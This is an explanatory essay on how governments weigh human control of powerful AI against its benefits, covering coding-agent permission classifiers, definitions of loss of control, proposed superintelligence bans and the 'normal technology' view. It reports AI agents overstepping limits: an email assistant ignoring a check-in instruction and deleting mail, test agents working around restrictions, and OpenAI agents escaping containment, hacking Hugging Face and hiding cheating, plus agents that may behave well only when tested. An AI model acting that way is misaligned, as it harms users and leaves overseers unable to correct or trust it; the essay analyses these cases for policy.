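# Human control and benefit in the regulation of powerful AI

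## What regulators weigh: control, trust and benefit

Governments regulate powerful AI mainly by setting rules for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and for the products companies build on them. They can require that people remain able to stop, correct or restrict these systems, and they can demand proof of this before release. Such requirements may prevent harm, but they may also deprive people of some of the systems' benefits, so regulators have to decide how much benefit to give up for how much control.

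A coding agent shows the choice on a small scale. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by planning a task, running commands and editing files until the job is done. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced an alternative in March 2026, acknowledged that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action, allows the safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

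Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the case for the change. Users were approving 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably without reading. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and showed each of them one plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Business customers on auto mode also shipped about 25% more finished code changes. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them careless, and the teams that switched early may already have been more productive. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

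A regulator writing a rule for such agents could require a person to approve every step, which gives up the extra output and adds little safety if people do approve steps without checking them. It could accept the automated check, but safety would then depend heavily on the quality of the classifier and on who gets to verify it. It could also leave single steps alone and require only that a person can see the plan beforehand and halt the work at any moment. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single actions, which is some evidence that people use their judgment better when they review plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often.

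### Controllability and trustworthiness

A rule about halting the agent concerns its controllability, the degree to which people can stop, override, redirect or restrict an AI system while it runs. A rule that lets the agent work unsupervised relies on its trustworthiness, the degree to which people can count on a system to behave as intended without intervention.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, give the more exact definition of controllability. A controllable system stays "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable by explicit control signals at runtime", and it keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody is sending such a signal. Without the condition about usefulness, a computer that is switched off would count as the most controllable. For the coding agent, interrupting means halting the job midway, along with any work the agent has handed to other agents.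 Overriding means that an instruction to leave the customer database alone takes priority over the agent's plan. Redirecting means moving the agent to another task or another route, and constraining means limiting what it can do, for example by removing its network access for the rest of the session.

Engineers have a version of the same idea. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, requires that a controllable system be able to show its state to a controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The first condition matters because a stop button is not much use to someone who cannot see what the agent is doing. The specification also allows the controller to be a person "or another external agent", so Anthropic's classifier would seem to qualify, although it is not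 human oversight, in which a person watches an AI system and has the power to intervene. A law that requires "control" without naming the controller leaves open whether a company must provide human oversight or can use an automated controller.

Standards bodies define trustworthiness more broadly. ISO/IEC TR 24028, as quoted in arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, defines it as "the ability to meet stakeholders’ expectations in a verifiable way". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, divides it into reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness, and mentions the ability to shut a system down among the ways to make it safe. On that reading, controllability is part of trustworthiness. The narrower reading, which separates the two, is more useful for a regulator because they require different evidence. A long record of good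 behaviour supports trust in a system, but only a test of its stop mechanism shows that the mechanism works.

Many machines are trustworthy without being controllable. Nobody can override a car's airbag in the milliseconds it takes to inflate, and drivers accept this because manufacturers test airbags thoroughly. With AI agents, it is a mistake to infer one property from the other. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, tried an autonomous assistant named OpenClaw on a small test mailbox, instructing it to check with her before acting. She then ran it on her real inbox, which was so large that the assistant stopped following that instruction and began deleting emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The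 OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international incident database, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The trial had given her a little evidence that the assistant behaved well and, as far as the accounts show, none about whether she could stop it.

Li and colleagues argue that a well-behaved agent can fail to stop because training gives it a preference for safe conduct rather than obedience to whoever holds authority while it runs. In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then pursued the forbidden goal by another route. Better training might eventually teach models to defer as part of good behaviour, but people most need a stop mechanism when training has failed, and a mechanism that depends on the same training could fail along with it.

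A system can also be controllable without being trustworthy. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated images that "undressed" women and girls. xAI was able to restrict it, but Ahmed reports that the company changed its approach only under the threat of government action. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In this case, xAI had control over Grok's images, while the women and girls in them had none. A rule requiring AI systems to be controllable therefore protects outsiders only if whoever holds that control has a reason to use it.

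### Loss of control

The incident with Yue's inbox was a failure of controllability, but it would not count as a loss of control in most policy documents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, reserve the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Yue only had to cross a room to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", because if control cannot be regained, the resulting state of the world is permanent, though it need not be extinction.

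*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers two ways humans could lose control of AI. In one, AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. In the other, people passively cede control as AI gradually gains influence in the economy, culture and government.

Other definitions require much less. The ISO/IEC specification describes an "out of control state" as any unsafe state in which a system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, and a broken connection is enough to cause one. Researchers at Tsinghua University's CISS in Beijing found no established definition of loss of control for AI in the Chinese literature. Their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes a system departing from set rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. Chin and colleagues define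 control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of their food supply through AI disruption without any AI gaining control of it, and they could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling the AI.

The definition matters because a legal duty may depend on it. If "loss of control" includes every agent that ignores a stop command, companies will be reporting everyday mishaps. If it means only what Bengio and colleagues mean, the duty will concern a danger that, in February 2026, they did not think current systems immediately posed, and regulators will have almost no past cases to learn from. From here on, the term has the rarer, more serious meaning.

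### What control does to benefit

Benefit is the value people get from an AI system, such as an evening saved, a disease caught earlier, or a working program that nobody had time to write. The developer's revenue is a poor measure of benefit because users and third parties may gain far more than the developer earns, or may lose. Benefit forgone is the value people would have had if a rule had not blocked, delayed or weakened the system. No one can observe it directly, because it is a comparison with a world without the rule.

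Control requirements reduce benefit in several ways. While a developer tests and documents a system, everyone who would have used it goes without. Limits on what a system may do remove its value wherever they apply. Bengio and colleagues give the example of critical environments, where restricting AI may reduce its benefits, but permitting it broadly may increase risk if the safeguards prove inadequate. Oversight takes staff time, and Anthropic observes in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Restricted access, such as release only to vetted customers, excludes everyone else. Finally, a system that has to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some harmless ones.

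Li and colleagues want more control, but they accept most of these drawbacks and add that a control layer brings new ways to fail and new disputes about who may intervene. An intervention can also do damage. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a company's records, the records may end up in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

Control can also add benefit, since people hold back from using systems they cannot stop. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose colleagues hated approving every step, but whose company thought skipping the checks altogether was too dangerous. He had been building his own checking tool and dropped it when auto mode arrived. This is a vendor's customer story, but it is plausible that a check the company could accept made long unattended sessions possible. Bengio and colleagues expect the same across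 society, where malfunctions and misuse would erode trust and slow adoption.

The claim holds better for organisations than for individuals. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting with permission checks switched off entirely. Many people will willingly use an unchecked system, at least when the permission prompts annoy them enough. So a burdensome requirement can leave people with less control over a system than a light one would, if users can bypass it.

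### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator deciding under uncertainty may allow a system whose harms outweigh its benefits (false approval), or block or delay one whose benefits outweigh its harms (false refusal). Tao (2025) notes in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* that too little and too much risk management are both suboptimal, and that reducing a risk to an acceptable level is more common than eliminating it. The risk that remains after all the required safeguards are in place is the residual risk.

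With a given body of evidence, a regulator can reduce false approvals only by increasing false refusals, and vice versa. Suppose ten of a hundred systems do more harm than good. A test fails eight of those ten and eighteen of the ninety good ones, so the regulator makes two false approvals and eighteen false refusals. The regulator then raises the pass mark, and the test fails nine of the harmful systems and thirty-six of the good ones. The stricter rule prevents one false approval but adds eighteen false refusals. That is a very bad tradeoff if the extra harmful system would have produced bad holiday itineraries, but probably a good one if it would have helped someone start an epidemic. A more accurate test would reduce both errors, which is one reason so much of the argument about AI rules is about the quality of testing.

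Of the two errors, false refusal is much harder to see. People harmed by a system complain, sue and talk to journalists. The OECD's database has an entry for Yue's deleted emails, but nobody can file one for a medicine that a blocked system would have helped to find. The people who would have benefited from a blocked system usually do not know it. Refusal also prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that could show it was a mistake, because a system that nobody may use builds up no record. Officials therefore hear far more about harmful approvals than about mistaken refusals, and have a personal reason to lean toward refusal.

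That does not settle which error is worse. A regulator can withdraw an approval when harm appears, but that is too late if the harm is irreversible, as it would be in the worst loss-of-control scenarios. Some false approvals are hard to notice too, because slow damage to skills or public debate may have no identifiable victim.

| | False approval | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake | Allowing a system whose harms outweigh its benefits | Blocking or delaying a system whose benefits outweigh its harms |
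| Who pays | The people it harms | The people it would have helped |
| What it leaves behind | Incidents, complaints, lawsuits | Usually nothing that anyone can count |
| How to correct it | Withdraw or restrict the system, if the harm is reversible | Allow the system later; the lost time is gone |
| With a coding agent | An unsupervised agent wipes a live database | Compulsory step-by-step approval holds up work the agent would have done safely |

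Regulators must also decide when to act, and face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. As NIST says of AI trade-offs in general, analysis can show how large this one is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake.

### The forms a rule can take

New rules are not the only protection. Tao describes them as a third line of defence, behind market forces and ethics in the first line and existing law in the second. Customers avoid software with poor security, for example, so developers have a motive to secure it. The market does less for people who are not customers, such as the women in Grok's images. Where the first two lines fail, governments have six main instruments:

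- A ban forbids a system or a use outright, whatever benefit it might bring.
- A licence is official permission that a developer or user must obtain before training, releasing or using a system.
- Control duties that rise with risk leave low-risk systems nearly free and demand more testing, monitoring and human oversight as the possible harm grows.
- Disclosure rules let the developer decide on release but oblige it to reveal what it knows about risks, safeguards and incidents.
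- Liability after harm lets the system go ahead and makes those responsible pay for the damage, which deters less when the damage would exceed anything they could pay.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which an authority relaxes some rules or helps a company to apply them.

Governments rarely choose just one of control, trust and benefit. The European Union's AI Act bans practices it considers unacceptably risky, imposes duties on systems in the middle tiers, and leaves minimal-risk systems largely unregulated.

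## The case for requiring control before any benefit is allowed

Some scientists, campaigners and legislators think regulators should not trade control against benefit once an AI system is powerful enough. They would forbid anyone to build such a system, whatever diseases it might cure, unless its developers can show that people will stay in control. This would mean bans and strict licences, but only for a limited class of systems. Most advocates call this class superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most fields.

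### The argument from irreversibility

The argument begins with the worst kind of mistaken approval, where an approved AI system escapes everyone's control and can resist recapture. Withdrawing the approval would then achieve nothing, and people would lose the benefits they expected along with much else. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defence secretary Des Browne compares the danger to nuclear war. He points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist a shutdown, while a superintelligent system could do all three. He thinks the world needed luck to get through the past eighty years even with nuclear weapons under human command.

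Testing may not reveal the danger. A capable agent could behave well during a test because it recognises the test, or because the test gives it no real chance to escape. A clean result would then be weak evidence of how the agent behaves after release.

Finally, benefits can be delayed without being lost entirely. A cure that arrives in 2045 instead of 2035 still helps everyone who has the disease from 2045 on. If regulators wrongly refuse a system, people therefore lose some years of benefit, but they could lose all the years that follow if an unsafe system is approved. Promising a larger benefit does little to justify that risk, because a loss of control would destroy the larger benefit too.

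The argument depends most on its premise about testing, as Browne's own historical example shows. Before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne tells the story as a contrast, since nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence. But it also shows that people will accept an irreversible risk when they have good grounds to think it tiny. If developers could offer such grounds for an AI system, the argument would support only a licence with a very demanding test, and benefit would count again for any system that passed.

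The argument also assumes that a superintelligent system would be reasonably likely to escape. Browne writes that there is no technical way in sight to control AI more intelligent than people, but the lack of a method does not establish how likely escape is. Anyone who expects such systems to be obedient by default will find the argument weak. The agents that Li and colleagues tested acknowledged a restriction and then worked around it, which is some reason not to count on obedience, although these agents were not superintelligent.

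### Agents that nobody can test safely

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a rule based on the testing premise. The rule concerns long-term planning agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), which endorses the proposal, describes these as agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans.

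The worry is clearest for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which steers them towards whatever earns the most reward. If people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans well enough can secure more of it by escaping their control. Cohen and colleagues expect the same of long-term planners in general, since almost any distant goal is easier to reach when nobody can interrupt the agent.

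CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) explains why such an agent is hard to test. To find out whether it would try to bypass human control, testers may have to give it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity could lead to the disaster the test was meant to prevent, but a capable agent may notice if the opportunity is fake.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during a safety exercise at OpenAI, more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data, to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. The incident is good evidence that a test can give agents a chance to escape. But this test also uncovered the agents' bad behaviour, so it is poor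 evidence that tests cannot do so, and nothing in Axios' account suggests that the escape was permanent.

Cohen and colleagues propose a rule: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). The rule forbids building these agents, not just releasing them, because one could escape from the developer's own computers. The words "sufficiently capable" exclude weaker planners, such as a program that schedules deliveries. The rule also excludes systems that only answer questions, since they are not planning agents. To enforce the rule, they rely on strict controls over the resources needed to build such an agent. A government could then intervene before the agent exists, without having to predict what it would do.

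Controlling these resources is difficult because they have other uses. As *AI Agents Should be Regulated* explains, developers can make an agent using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as its controller. A forbidden agent would require much the same resources as a permitted chatbot, so the controls would have to cover both or depend on another way to tell them apart. Someone must also decide what counts as sufficiently capable without testing any agent above that threshold.

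### What a ban would still permit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI), not just superintelligence. He and the institute understand AGI as AI that combines independence, breadth and expert skill as people do. He expects AGI to absorb power rather than give it to its builders. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. The prohibitions would mainly cover a runaway process leading to superintelligence. The managed category includes the powerful general systems that already exist, and he expects many grey areas there. He wants the prohibitions to rest on definitions "as crisp as possible", and he thinks most prohibitions need international agreement because a developer can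 usually get around a local ban by moving.

His institute, the Future of Life Institute, proposed rules along these lines in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), which rates each system on three properties. Autonomy means carrying out long tasks or consequential actions with little human oversight. Generality means handling a wide range of tasks, including some the system wasn't specifically trained for. Intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best. The rules become stricter with each property a system has to a high degree, and a separate cap limits computing power.

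| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of an assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
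| 4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The institute calls a system "Tool AI" if people can control it with the degree of assurance required for its tier, and it wants far more of these tools. It puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in tier 1 because AlphaFold is superhuman at one task but neither general nor autonomous. It put OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, in tier 2.

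This is also why the institute expects most benefits to survive. It believes developers can capture almost all the benefits people hope for from AGI by building tools for specific problems, such as road safety, cancer diagnosis, pandemic prevention and education. AlphaFold, for example, contributed to a Nobel Prize without being able to plan anything. But it is only one example, and protein folding is an unusually well-defined problem. People value coding agents because they can do many kinds of tasks and also work alone.

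Such an agent probably belongs in tier 3. The institute already rated o3 strong in generality and intelligence in February 2025, and a comparable model that works for hours without supervision adds autonomy. Its developer would then have to prove mathematically that it will never resist being turned off. The institute proposes having AI write software that people can verify, instead of releasing "unverifiable black-box neural networks", a phrase that fits the models behind every coding agent today. Rules that seemed to limit future systems in early 2025 would now block some widely used products until somebody found a way to supply the proof.

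The broadest campaign makes a less detailed demand. In 2025 Browne joined the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate American bill, gives two conditions for ending the ban: most scientists must agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public must firmly support it. An earlier open letter, published after the release of GPT-4, had called for laboratories to pause for at least six months, and the 2025 statement replaces that time limit with conditions. The first condition follows from the testing premise, and could be met if that premise turned out to be false. The second has a different basis, since it would let the public refuse even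 a superintelligence that scientists agreed was safe.

Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition for a global ban. He notes that the country's AI Security Institute can evaluate companies' models only if the companies agree. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that legislators in both Britain and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence by September 2026.

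### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes two main measures, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in the development of advanced AI.

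According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced bill would ban any system that meets either part of its definition of superintelligence. The first part covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a broader definition that included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The change matters for a system that roughly equals people, which the earlier wording would have banned.

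The bill also bans systems on the way to superintelligence. Del Schlangen, a critic, writes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill names six "precursor" traits, meaning features of a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any one of these characteristics, even for internal use.

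The pause covers a wider group of systems. Stan reports that it applies to those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a hundredth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Because the pause has no fixed end date, delays by Congress in funding the department or by the president in staffing it could prolong the pause without another vote on AI.

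After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. A new scientific board would advise the department. Only systems that show none of the six traits would be eligible for this licence, so the more broadly officials and courts read the list of traits, the fewer systems could get a charter.

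*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violations of the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer meant to build a banned system. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of the time.

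Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before the full text was out. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. He objects to a permanent ban by one country. The argument from irreversibility supports his objection to permanence. If the reason for a ban is that nobody can yet show that superintelligence can be controlled, the ban should end when somebody can, as the 2025 statement provides. A later Congress could repeal the act, but the bill gives developers no standard of proof to work towards.

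In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors with little or no human direction. A day earlier METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's part in the research. Casar said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

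The reason for singling out this process is speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do the work of AI researchers, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Software could improve without new chip factories, so progress could outpace society's ability to adapt. That would also leave less time to test each new system, which would strengthen the testing premise.

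It is still unclear what the skinny bill would forbid. When the podcast's hosts asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger act, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, according to Reason. Researchers at AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. A workable ban would have to say how much human direction is enough. METR's finding suggests that AI can already double the pace of the work while people remain in charge.

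### Objections and replies

Critics say that the definitions catch systems people already use. Reason cites the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are precursor traits, so on the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw current frontier models. In reply, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. That is true, since smaller systems fall below the threshold for the pause, but it does not address the objection about precursors. A supporter could reply that if today's models have these traits, the danger has arrived sooner than expected and the ban is working as intended. That position is consistent, but the ban would then take away benefits people already have, and its sponsors could no longer present it as a limit on hypothetical machines.

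The objection counts against this bill's drafting more than against bans in general. A limit on computing power is much easier to apply than the phrase "could lead to", and Aguirre prefers it partly for that reason. But it is less accurate, because a cap on operations would stop a very large but harmless model and miss a small dangerous one. Every improvement in training methods also makes small models more capable.

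A second objection is that people who die of a disease during a ban get nothing from a cure that comes later, so it is not quite true that benefits can wait. Advocates reply that medical tools would still be legal. Casar spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs" when presenting the bill, and the Future of Life Institute thinks narrow tools could save millions of lives a year on the roads. The strength of this reply depends on how much general systems would add to narrow ones, and the institute's "almost all" rests on examples, not on an estimate. Advocates can also say that a loss of control would kill or disempower the patients too. That reply works for a pause of a few years if the risk is substantial, but it is much weaker for a permanent ban, under which the benefits of superintelligence would never arrive.

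Many also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Software is easy to copy and hide, and a laboratory could train a forbidden system in secret. Aguirre replies that inspectors should watch the hardware. The most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Unlike uranium, a chip can enforce rules itself. Many phones already refuse unapproved operating systems and become useless to a thief, and Aguirre would build similar locks into AI chips:

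- The chip reports its location and shuts down in a forbidden place.
- It connects only to chips on an approved list, which limits the size of any cluster.
- It performs a licensed amount of computation and then stops until the authority renews the licence. Withholding renewal turns the model off.
- It runs a model no faster than a set speed.

This is a serious answer for large clusters of chips that have the locks. It does not cover chips already sold without them, and it works across borders only if the countries that make and buy the chips take part. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department and the State Department seek international agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a domestic pause without such agreements, chiefly because a rival country might pull ahead.

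Even with full cooperation, the locks would give inspectors only part of what they need. A meter can show that a cluster performed 10²⁶ operations last month, but not whether they trained a long-term planning agent or a climate model. Inspectors would also need access to the code and to the people who wrote it.

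## The case for putting benefit first

The opposite policy is to let developers build and release powerful AI by default, and to act on harms as they appear. Its supporters think bans and strict licences would take away large benefits to prevent disasters that ordinary safeguards can handle, or that may never come.

### AI as an ordinary technology

The best-known defence of this outlook is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

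They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish inventing a method, such as large language models, from building products and from the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A model that passes the bar exam is not yet much use to a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Factories had to reorganise before electricity made them more productive. Slow adoption would give institutions time to notice harms and respond to them.

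*AI as Normal Technology* proposes controlling AI through many ordinary measures, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, formal verification and "least privilege". Least privilege gives a coding agent access only to the files it needs for the job, and a circuit breaker automatically halts the agent when it crosses a set limit. Neither requires the agent to have good values, and if one measure fails, another may still work.

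Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands. Nonproliferation relies on one barrier, so a cheaper way of training models could suddenly defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online law review, took the essay to imply that AI safety laws passed now would have the wrong targets.

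Slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who can do damage without reorganising a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had accepted their view of the labour market but seemed to favour stopping companies from selling dangerous models. They answer that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws faster than any human for years, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to the systems under test. A would-be bioterrorist who gets help from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology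 products and track dangerous materials.

They also set out three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. The Sanders–Casar bill has the first two but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it.

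Aguirre compared AI chips to enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no such physical bottleneck, because the core techniques are well known and openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months. Access to chips may still determine who trains the largest model first, so the disagreement is partly about how useful a delay of some months would be. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could provide such time. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which is a serious weakness in a policy that depends on it.

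The events of 2026 give their thesis mixed support. Thompson found the economy behaving as they would expect, with low unemployment and rising employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. But adoption has been fast inside AI companies. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts does not limit what AI can do inside a company that is using it to build the next model.

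Narayanan and Kapoor originally claimed that their framework would survive even recursive self-improvement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. By July 2026 Narayanan had made the claim more conditional. In a conference address, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, though the prospect did not worry him much. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects such self-improvement within two to ten years, and predicts that it would invalidate any assurance about what AI cannot do.

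The attack on Hugging Face also challenges the claim in their 2025 guide that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a safety exercise. Least privilege and better monitoring might have stopped the agents. That supports using ordinary measures, but somebody still has to make sure developers use them before release.

### The argument from delay

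Drug regulation offers the best evidence of what people lose while a useful product waits for permission. American companies may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1962 they have had to prove that it is effective as well as safe.

In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, Gieringer (1985) reasoned that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, introducing it a year late results in 1,000 avoidable deaths. He estimated that from 1960 to 1977 new drugs lowered American death rates from conditions such as high blood pressure and stroke by 33 to 68 deaths a year per 100,000 people. By his reasoning, delaying all those drugs by a year would have led to roughly 73,000 to 150,000 avoidable deaths in a population of about 220 million. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which favours reducing or abolishing FDA rules, puts his estimate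 of the deaths from delay in the hundreds of thousands.

Gieringer called the drugs' share of the decline a "best guess", based on mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts. A later study, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005), examined the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, under which companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. It estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. As an extreme upper bound, it put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 life-years, less than a third of the gain. The study calculated the life-years saved by converting estimated economic gains rather than by counting patients, and NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* repeats its cautions about the method.

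Delays do the most harm in an emergency. The economist Casey Mulligan, whose work the Becker Friedman Institute summarises, estimated that a half-year wait for covid vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars, even though the FDA had accelerated its process.

Critics of fast approval point out that withdrawals account for only part of the harm. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites research finding that drugs given priority review were twice as likely to need later label changes. The same article reports that these drugs gave patients a median gain of 0.175 years of healthy life, compared with 0.007 for drugs under standard review, so the extra risk may well have been worth taking. Another route, accelerated approval, lets companies sell a drug before they have confirmed its benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology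 Drug Indications* examined 57 such approvals. Patients got the drugs about four and a half years sooner, and the FDA withdrew none for safety reasons. But one in five of the follow-up trials failed to meet its requirements, and one treatment stayed approved for more than eleven years before the agency withdrew it for lack of evidence that it worked.

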